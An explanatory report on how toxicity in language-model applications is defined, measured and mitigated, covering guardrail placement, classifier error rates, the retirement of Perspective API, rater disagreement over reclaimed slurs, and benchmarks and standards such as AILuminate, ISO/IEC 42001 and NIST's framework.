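# Toxicity mitigation in language models: why there is no industry standard, and how safeguards are chosen for an application

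## What toxicity is and where it can be reduced

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from large collections of human writing, much of it from the internet. Some of that writing is abusive, and a model can learn to write the same way. Toxicity is the usual name for such rude, insulting, hateful or threatening language. People disagree about exactly where toxicity begins, and the threshold depends on the application, but clear cases are easy to recognise.

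One common definition is that language is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition comes from Perspective API, a free text-scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and DeepMind (2021) adopted it for research on toxic text generation. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's language model assistant for the third time how to return a kettle, and the assistant might reply, "I have told you twice already. Are you slow, or can you just not read?" Even if the reply goes on to give the correct returns address, it is toxic because it is rude and the customer may well close the window.

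The same assistant could fail the customer in other ways. Politely promising sixty days for returns when the shop allows thirty would be misinformation. Offering refunds less readily to customers with foreign-sounding names, however politely, would be bias. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful output, describes bias as a systematic skew in what a model produces. Bias often shows only across many replies, so checking one reply at a time can easily miss it.

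Hate speech is closer to toxicity. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks or demeans people on the basis of religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor, and notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of it. The kettle reply insults an impatient customer, but it would be hate speech only if it attacked an identity factor such as the customer's nationality. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that a tool built to detect toxicity may miss hate speech, which can contain no rude words. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), however, counts hate and bias as forms of toxic content.

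### The path of a request

Several people could have stopped the kettle reply, some long before the customer typed anything. The model creator, the organisation that trains the model, has the first chance. It gathers text and usually cleans it in the order given in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), removing low-quality text first, then duplicates, then toxic text. The creator trains the model on what is left, then trains it further to answer helpfully and to decline some requests.

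The deployer is the organisation that puts a model into an application people use. It gets involved after the model has been trained, so it can read whatever the creator publishes about the data and training, and it can pick a different model, but it cannot clean the training data.

An input check can screen the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output check can screen the model's reply before it reaches the customer. Such checks are guardrails. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, its output or both and determines whether and how to act on them, for example by blocking a message or altering a reply. The last stage is human review, in which a member of the shop's staff reads the reply before it goes out or reads flagged conversations afterwards.

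The deployer can in principle control everything from the input check onward, but a hosting platform often makes some of the choices by default. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform set separate filters for inputs and outputs. For many text models, if a customer sets no filter, Microsoft filters content of medium severity or worse in four categories (hate and fairness, self-harm, sexual content and violence). Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a service that instead scores each generated response and returns a flag, leaving the application's developers to decide what to do about it.

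How the shop obtains the model matters as much. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely, then adds layers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs. Protections of this kind come with OpenAI's hosted service, but a deployer that downloads one of its open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can run and alter, gets only the trained model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cautions that some developers and enterprises will have to add their own safeguards to match those in the hosted service.

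One organisation can also hold both roles. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (2024) describes how IBM used the same family of detectors in producing its Granite models and in deployment.

Some of these words have different meanings in European law. Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, with an exception for some uses. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", a term that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists among the Act's definitions. The shop would probably be both if it built the assistant itself and runs it under its own name.

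### Four families of measures and what they cost

Around 2024 Kensho, which builds AI for the financial-data firm S&P Global, published a short guide called *An introduction to mitigating toxicity in LLMs*. The guide sorts the available measures into four groups: data, training, human review and outside tools, which it calls auxiliary.

Filtering the training data takes processing time, which grows in proportion to the number of items in the data set, whether the creator uses a list of banned words or a trained model to find the toxic ones. Wang and colleagues cite findings, which Kensho leaves out, that filtering out toxic text also weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity and can remove text that uses the dialects of minority groups or mentions those groups.

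Training the model to avoid toxic replies addresses the root cause of the problem, in Kensho's view, and a creator that succeeded would have less need to filter its data. But nobody knows beforehand how much a given training method will help, and Kensho calls any prediction a guess at best. The creator has to try the method and then watch the results over time, and both steps take longer as models grow. For most deployers, the more basic obstacle is that these methods require retraining, which Dong and colleagues point out is expensive and may be impossible when the model is closed.

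Human review requires labour and causes delay. People can step in during training, at deployment or while the system is running, when they can hold back a prompt or a response. This may be workable for an application with few users. Kensho contrasts this with ChatGPT, which receives millions of requests a day and would need a very large staff to read every input and response.

Outside tools do much the same job without the human reader. A small software package sits between the user and the model and checks what passes between them. Kensho rates these tools as easy to install because neither the data nor the model has to change, and adds that some come with documentation and support staff. They still delay every request they check. Kensho found this family of methods the most helpful of the four for improving its own product quickly. That preference makes sense for a company with a running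 service and little time, but it is a weaker guide for model creators, who Kensho says "can and should" ensure best practice on safety.

The second part of Kensho's *An Introduction to mitigating toxicity in LLMs* describes a test in which the company sent 1,402 toxic prompts to several models and scored the responses with three tools: Detoxify, Perspective API and Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta. Perspective required sending data to a third party and had a default limit of one query per second. Llama Guard needed a graphics processor. The tools' average scores for the same models also differed, but the difference doesn't show which tool was right. Kensho chose to investigate Llama Guard further, partly because it could run on Kensho's own servers and partly because its instructions could be rewritten for finance.

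Kensho writes in the first guide that there is "no de facto industry standard for mitigating toxicity" because the problem keeps changing. It adds that how well a solution works depends on the scope of the model and its application, and is related to where the guardrails sit and how many there are. Kensho presents both claims as a practitioner's judgement and offers no measurements for either.

Dong and colleagues doubt that any single method will suit every guardrail, since requirements differ between countries and between a company's internal systems and public ones. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard so that each developer could supply its own written policy, which suggests that the industry has not agreed on one. Researchers did share a way of measuring toxicity for some years. Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective API the de facto standard for this, but a shared measure does not determine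 which guardrails a company should install. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

### Counting a check's mistakes

Most of these measures rely on a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and it learns to distinguish the two by what the examples in each group have in common.

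The threshold is the score above which the system acts, perhaps by blocking the text or passing it to a person. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.51 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, but raising it to 0.95 catches only the second.

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that a check flags. A check that flags 180 out of 200 toxic replies has a detection rate of 90%.

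The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the check flags by mistake. If it wrongly flags 490 out of 9,800 acceptable replies, the rate is 5%.

The base rate is the share of all texts passing through the system that are truly toxic. It depends on the model, the users and what they ask for, so moving the threshold does not change it.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 10,000 replies in a week and 200 of them are toxic, a base rate of 2%. With the detection rate and false-positive rate just given, an output check would produce these counts:

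| | Toxic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies are toxic, so the check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 27%. Precision is this low even though the check wrongly flags only one acceptable reply in twenty, because acceptable replies outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1. In an application where a fifth of the replies are toxic, the same check would have a precision of 82%.

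Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when toxic text is rare. The check in the table is 94.9% accurate, but a check that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Google gives a similar example of a class that appears 1% of the time, where a useless model can reach 99% accuracy by never predicting that class.

A deployer might combine a tool with a reviewer so that the reviewer reads only the flagged replies. At twenty seconds a reply, reading all 10,000 would take about 56 hours, while reading the 670 flagged ones would take under four. The 20 toxic replies that the check did not flag would still reach customers.

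The shop could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then usually miss more toxic replies. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. A better classifier makes this tradeoff smaller but can't always remove it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, though a program can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of words. The proof doesn't estimate how often real guardrails err, so a deployer still has to count both false alarms and missed toxic replies in its own system.

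A base rate of 2% is plausible for a general chatbot. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly, and ran two classifiers on them. Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' turns and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. The proportion flagged can differ widely from the true base rate. The check in the table, for example, flags 6.7% of replies when 2% are toxic. People also choose which chats to share, so the sample may not be representative. The differences between services are perhaps more useful to a deployer than the averages. OpenAI's tool flagged 1.8% of turns from Perplexity, an AI search service, and 6.3% from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. On all five services, chatbot replies tended to be more toxic in conversations where the users' messages were more toxic, so a shop can't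 assume that its base rate will match that of another company running the same model for different users.

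## Why toxicity has no agreed definition or measure

A standard for preventing toxicity would need a shared definition, a measure that gives the same text the same score from year to year, and results that still hold when a model moves from one application to another. Toxicity has none of these. The evidence is strong for the lack of a stable measure, fairly strong for the lack of a shared definition, and weaker for the failure of results to carry over between applications.

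Perspective API became the usual measure of toxicity without meeting any of these conditions, so a measure can become standard just because enough people find it convenient. But a deployer can learn little from such a measure about whether an assistant will insult customers.

### A definition that depends on the reader

Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, which is a prediction researchers can test. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's annotation scheme let raters mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, while the published definition requires both.

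Toxic comments can also keep people on a site. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid every post or comment that Detoxify scored above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group, about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen. This group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook than the other participants, a difference of about 1.3 minutes a day, and more time on sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Detoxify learned from raters who used nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's, so the extension was hiding text that, by that definition, should have made people leave.

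People can stay on a platform without enjoying what they read. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. A hateful post seemed to leave readers worse off, since they tended to ask for more money to read others like it. A profane post did not seem to have this effect, and readers found it more entertaining than a milder version. Both kinds of post count as toxic under Perspective's definition. Northwestern University (2026) reports on another experiment, in which ranking toxic posts lower in a feed reduced people's exposure to them without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform.

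Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text. That seems right, although all of this evidence comes from social media, where some people go to watch arguments. A customer trying to return a kettle has less reason to stay after being insulted, so the definition may suit a shop's chatbot better than the comment sections Jigsaw wrote it for.

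Researchers use other definitions too. *Detoxification for LLM* gives a version of Perspective's alongside a broader one, which covers unethical statements that contain offensiveness, hate or bias. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of conversations among software developers, separates hostility towards people from hostility towards code and accepts harsh technical criticism if it stays professional. Calling a colleague's code hopeless might be toxic under Perspective's definition and acceptable under this one. Both definitions are valid, and the second suits programmers, who have to be able to criticise code. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) make the more general point in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that what counts as a violation depends on the policy and on the community where the words appear.

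### Whose judgement a label records

The lack of a precise definition matters more because raters often label the same texts differently. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) cites evidence that people who hold negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against that group as hateful. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, describe earlier findings that raters in different countries disagreed substantially, partly because they read sarcasm differently, and that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

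Some researchers now treat disagreement among raters as data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, lists collections of toxicity labels that also record the raters' race, politics or views on free speech. A data set that keeps only the majority vote omits both the disagreement and these details about the raters, and a classifier trained on it learns only the majority's label.

A natural remedy is to ask the people whom the speech targets, but reclaimed slurs are a hard case. These are slurs that members of a targeted group use among themselves out of affection or pride. The same word may be an attack when an outsider uses it, and a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it.

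Chance and colleagues gathered about 12,000 posts and picked 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur against gay men). They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters to judge slurs that their own communities had reclaimed, and 21 people finished the task. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random ratings. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Knowing the author's identity would not have helped much, since agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18 when raters assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider.

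Raters from the same community gave different answers. There were few raters, all recruited through groups for AI researchers, so the figures can't be used to estimate how whole communities would divide.

In *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026), Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to audit the tools that might replace Perspective. They tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They also tested four general-purpose language models, and included Perspective for comparison. Each classified the slur in a post as reclaimed or derogatory. If a system returned only a safety verdict, the researchers counted "unsafe" as derogatory. The correct label was the one most human raters had chosen, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

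The systems agreed poorly with the raters. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges on a similar scale, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. Most of the systems were no more accurate than a program that called every post reclaimed, which would have been right 59% of the time. On the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the raters less often than chance would predict. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models.

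The researchers also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for reclaimed uses. But it rose because ShieldGemma became more lenient towards derogatory posts as well, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. Chance and Chang did not test the definitions on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard because they treat those models' policies as fixed. Kensho, however, chose an earlier Llama Guard partly because Kensho could rewrite the model's instructions.

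Some of this failure comes from the human labels used to score the systems. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and the human raters also agreed most on the b-word and least on the n-word. When raters barely agree, their majority vote is a weak guide to the truth, and a system can score badly against it without being clearly wrong. WildGuard's result is harder to explain this way, since it flagged almost everything. But its developers designed it mainly to check exchanges between people and chatbots, and these were social media posts.

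### Seventeen lists of categories

Companies that sell or release moderation tools can't wait for agreement, so they write their own taxonomies, which are lists of harm categories with definitions. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 174 categories in 17 such schemes. They were studying child safety, so the sample includes several benchmarks about children, and the categories cover far more than toxicity. By their count, 104 of the definitions describe a model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, 15 describe the user's own state, and the other 30 are too vague to sort.

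These are some of the schemes:

| Scheme | Categories | What the definitions describe |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 4 | Output |
| Perspective API | 6 | Output |
| CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark | 12 | Intent (8), user's state (4) |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | 13 | Output (12), user's state (1) |
| WildGuard | 13 | Too vague to sort |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 | Output |
| Anthropic's usage policy | 14 | Intent |
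| KORA, a child-safety benchmark | 26 | Output |

Egal and Taskin use "output" loosely, to mean roughly the text itself as opposed to the person who wrote it. They apply the label to all six of Perspective's categories, although Jigsaw built Perspective to score comments that people write.

The coverage of a tool's categories can matter more to a deployer than their number. OpenAI's tool has a category for harassing language "towards any target", which would probably cover the shop assistant's reply about the kettle. Llama Guard 3 has a hate category for responses that demean people because of sensitive personal characteristics, but none of its 14 categories covers an ordinary insult. A shop that replaced one tool with the other would change its definition of toxicity, perhaps without noticing. Such differences may also partly explain why Detoxify and OpenAI's tool flagged different shares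 of the same ShareChat conversations.

### The rise and end of a shared measure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help people moderate online comments. It was free, answered in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues give these as reasons for its success, along with Google's reputation and documentation that was unusually good for a commercial tool. Later researchers had another reason to use Perspective, because earlier researchers had used it and results from the same tool were easier to compare.

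Language model developers then adopted it too. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, called the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark "really the standard evaluation technique" for toxicity in these models. She named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the benchmark works. Its creators took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. A tester has a model write 25 new continuations for each prompt and sends them to Perspective, counting any that score above 0.5 as toxic. The tester can then report the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, or the share of prompts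 that yield at least one toxic continuation.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critiqued the tool and 83 tested it against other labelled data. The remaining 140 used Perspective to measure toxicity: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Using the same tool to filter a model's training data and grade the finished model can hide the tool's errors. Suppose Perspective wrongly scores a harmless expression as toxic. The filter removes the expression from the data, the model seldom produces it, and the model gets a better toxicity score, so the mistake looks like an improvement. A veiled insult that Perspective misses stays in the data, and Perspective will miss it again when the model repeats it. Many of Perspective's known mistakes involve African-American English and writing by and about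 LGBTQIA+ people. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the tool for both purposes amplifies such errors, but they acknowledge that their case is qualitative, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

The instability is much better documented. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers and did not announce every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts sentences, which the dataset's creators had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts were no longer rated toxic, and 232 were newly rated toxic. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts give 46%.

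The researchers then rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a widely used public benchmark that had been running for about six months. Results changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The models with the least toxic output hardly moved. Lower down, the differences were already tiny, and some models 17 places apart in the new ranking differed by less than two percentage points in their share of toxic output. An unannounced update to the scoring tool could therefore erase a ten-place lead that someone had relied on to choose a model.

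Perspective's scores also meant different things in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An application with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the English insult and allowed the Hindi one. This example is a single word, but they also cite evidence that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or exactly what they saw, so outsiders who measured these gaps could not explain them.

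Perspective's scores were hard to interpret even in English. Jigsaw normalised them against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of toxicity in an application where 2% of replies are toxic. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long reply that became toxic after that point could pass.

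Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective partly because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another. After December 31, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a comparable score for a new model. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, which future researchers can use as a fixed point of comparison.

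They also set out ten requirements for a successor. On the technical side, it should:

- record the version behind every result;
- state what it measures and where that stops applying;
- take into account who is speaking to whom;
- give scores that reflect how far people agree;
- report performance separately for each language.

The rest concern how people run it. They should:

- keep it independent of vendors and of whatever it evaluates;
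- open its weights, data and annotation rules to inspection;
- define toxicity together with the communities affected;
- publish the results of audits and what changed afterwards;
- spread the funding so that no single funder's departure ends it.

They judge that no available classifier meets even the first two technical requirements together. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The name of OpenAI's moderation model always points to the latest version, so the underlying model may change, much as Perspective did.

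Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding from this record that Perspective is worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published its own bias tests, training data and descriptions of its models, which gave critics plenty to examine. Outsiders cannot tell whether its closed competitors have the same faults or worse ones.

### When the scorer, the task or the subject changes

Newer benchmarks often use a language model as the judge, with written instructions on what to count as unsafe, but their results still disagree. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected responses from 13 open models to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, all of which draw on the usage policies of large AI companies. They then had all five benchmarks' scorers judge the same responses. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer judged 97% of responses unsafe, while the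 other four judged about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe.

Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive. Their breakdown by type of harm is more relevant to toxicity. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.84. For hate, harassment and violence, the correlation was 0.39. Benchmark builders seem to agree on what helping with fraud looks like, but much less on what hate looks like. Correlations were as low for privacy and political campaigning, which also depend heavily on context.

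Poor definitions are also common across language-model benchmarks generally. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition or none.

A deployer also needs to know whether a published result will hold for its own application. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking five models to summarise the prompts from four established benchmarks instead of responding to them. On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of GPT-3.5's output that Perspective flagged rose from 3.2% to 18.1%. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with dangerous requests, the success rate of those requests tended to fall instead, dropping from 89% to 13% for one Mistral model.

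Neither change necessarily means that a model behaved better or worse. A faithful summary of an insult repeats some of it, but a request for dangerous instructions can be summarised without giving any. A company can't tell from a benchmark whether its summaries should include insults. If it summarises customer complaints, it might want them left in so that its staff know what happened.

Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to fit finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering. Perspective then flagged less of the models' output in all four subjects. In finance, the rate for GPT-3.5's responses to the toxic prompts fell to zero. The researchers think that classifiers miss toxicity when it is expressed in specialist vocabulary. This would be a concern for a bank, but the rewriting may also have softened some prompts. Another language model rated most of the rewrites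 at least 4 out of 5, which makes heavy softening less likely but doesn't rule it out. The instability of the measures is a more lasting result than the percentages, which are a poor guide to current models because the ones tested are several generations old.

Guardrails raise the same problem because developers usually train and test each one under a single fixed policy, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes about tools for images and text. Training on written policies doesn't necessarily help. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that it raised a small guardrail model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with policies of the same kind, but hardly at all on two others. There is still little evidence of this sort, and almost none comes from live applications.

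### Reasons that lie with companies and researchers

Kensho said there was no standard because the problem keeps changing. People do coin new slurs and coded insults, and a classifier that never changes will miss them, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. But change alone can't explain why results stopped being comparable, because version numbers would have solved much of that problem. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, gives each test a version number and raises it whenever a change would affect the results.

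Secrecy is another obstacle. Besides Jigsaw not disclosing details about its annotators, OpenAI publishes its moderation categories but not where it draws the line within them, according to Chance and Chang. WildGuard's documentation lists 13 kinds of harm, but the tool's output doesn't identify which one it found. Social media platforms have also restricted researchers' access to data since 2024, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Whether greater openness would bring companies closer to a common definition is uncertain. The raters who disagreed about reclaimed slurs had seen the same posts, which is a reason for doubt. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep conversation logs private, because the logs contain what their users wrote.

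Hartmann and colleagues argue that academic incentives discourage researchers from maintaining shared tools. Universities treat upkeep as "service labour", which earns less credit than new results, and grants run out long before a tool stops needing maintenance. This is plausible, and the 241 papers show how many researchers relied on a tool that none of them controlled. But the paper has no data on careers or funding to show that incentives are the cause. Shared tools can also survive the loss of their first owner. In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the industry consortium MLCommons instead of closing it.

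Jigsaw's account of falling demand may also be part of the answer. A deployer that can write its own policy for a guardrail has less need for a general toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes that policy then chooses the definition of toxicity.

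## Which standards exist and what they leave open

Kensho wrote that toxicity mitigation has no de facto industry standard. "Standard" can also mean a benchmark, an official document or a legal duty, and some of these do cover toxicity. They differ in how much they help a company choose guardrails.

A de facto standard is a tool or practice that most people have adopted without anyone requiring it. Perspective API became one for measuring toxicity, though not for choosing guardrails, and nothing has clearly taken its place.

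A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems. AILuminate, the most ambitious benchmark for the safety of chat systems, gives each system a grade. A deployer can use the grade to choose between models, but not to decide whether to filter inputs, outputs or both.

Formal standards come from official bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most of those for AI describe how to manage risks or run tests. China's standard is an exception because it sets numerical limits and lists some measures companies should take.

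The law also has a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. Courts usually apply it to the facts of a case after harm happens, so a deployer can't look up a list of sufficient measures beforehand. Following a recognised standard may still help its defence.

### How AILuminate grades a chat system

MLCommons, the consortium that took over Dynabench, built AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops testing tools. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) call it the first comprehensive "industry-standard" benchmark for the risks of AI products. Their reasons are that anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus, and that the contributors included staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Intel and many universities. MLCommons also set up an organisation to maintain the benchmark after its release.

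The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The other two are sexual content and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Three suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official tests. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some ask for harmful content directly, and others use a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher.

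In an official test, the system answers each prompt once. Several evaluator models then judge whether each answer breaks the written rules for any hazard, and MLCommons combines their verdicts. Some evaluators are safety models trained further on answers that three people had labelled by majority vote, and others are general-purpose models with special instructions. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise install the same evaluators as a guardrail and get a perfect score for a system that is not perfectly safe.

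The system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference system broke the rules on 2% of prompts, the grades for a test of 12,000 prompts would work out as follows:

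| Grade | Rule | Answers that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A deployer who wants to avoid toxicity should check the separate grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard as well as the overall grade. In this example, a system could give hateful answers to 100 of the 1,000 hate prompts and still earn a Very Good overall if it did nothing else wrong, but its grade for hate would reveal the problem.

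The grades are also less exact than they appear in the table. The evaluators err towards labelling answers unsafe because MLCommons wanted them to miss as few violations as possible. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which cancels some of the error, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. The score counts only harmful answers, so a system that refused every prompt would be graded Excellent. MLCommons discourages developers from training a system to refuse the tested topics and can exclude those who do, but AILuminate doesn't measure over-refusal.

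### Why a good grade does not settle the matter

AILuminate's rules on hate would permit many insults. An answer breaks the rules if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The rules allow answers that demean people for other reasons, and Ghosh and colleagues give profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples. The shop assistant that asked a customer whether he could read would probably not break the rules. They also make exceptions for fiction and for educational material, such as an account of hateful views in history.

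AILuminate treats sexual content more flexibly. It accepts clinical descriptions of sex but not pornography or erotic chat. However, it classes sexual content as a contextual hazard, which may be harmful in one application and wanted in another, so whoever applies the assessment standard can leave the category out. An adult fiction service might do so, but a children's tutor should not. The only other contextual hazard is specialised advice. Hate is part of the baseline that MLCommons intends for all models everywhere, so deployers can't adjust it in the same way, even though harsh language also suits some applications better than others.

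MLCommons describes the benchmark as one for general-purpose chat, with a single prompt and a single reply. A one-turn test can't reproduce what happened when the customer asked about the kettle for the third time and the assistant insulted him. The prompt writers also weren't trying to imitate impatient customers.

Deployers also usually change the system that MLCommons tested. Nearly all of them add a system prompt, the standing instructions that define a model's job and how it should behave. The benchmark's rules require anyone who advertises a result to present a system with a new system prompt as untested. So if a shop adds "You are a cheerful assistant for kitchen goods" to a model graded Very Good, the resulting assistant is ungraded. A shop that downloads the model on its own may also lose any guardrails that the creator's hosted service had during the test.

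The published grades are also dated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Very Good grades for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, tested with guardrails, and for Gemma 2 and two Phi models, tested without. Developers have since replaced these models, some several times. The same report describes a draft version of AILuminate that tests systems with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Nearly every system scored worse under attack, some by a full grade or more, but MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so buyers can't use the results to choose one.

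AILuminate is still useful for ruling models out. A Poor grade for hate is a good reason to choose another model, because the benchmark defines hate narrowly and its prompts are not especially tricky. A good grade is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in a particular application.

### Standards for managing risk

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the requirements. A certificate would show that the shop has a procedure for managing its assistant's risks, but not how often the assistant insults people.

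The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A companion profile for generative AI, from 2024, lists hateful content among twelve risks and suggests actions to address them. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and a deployer that follows it still has to choose its own classifier and threshold.

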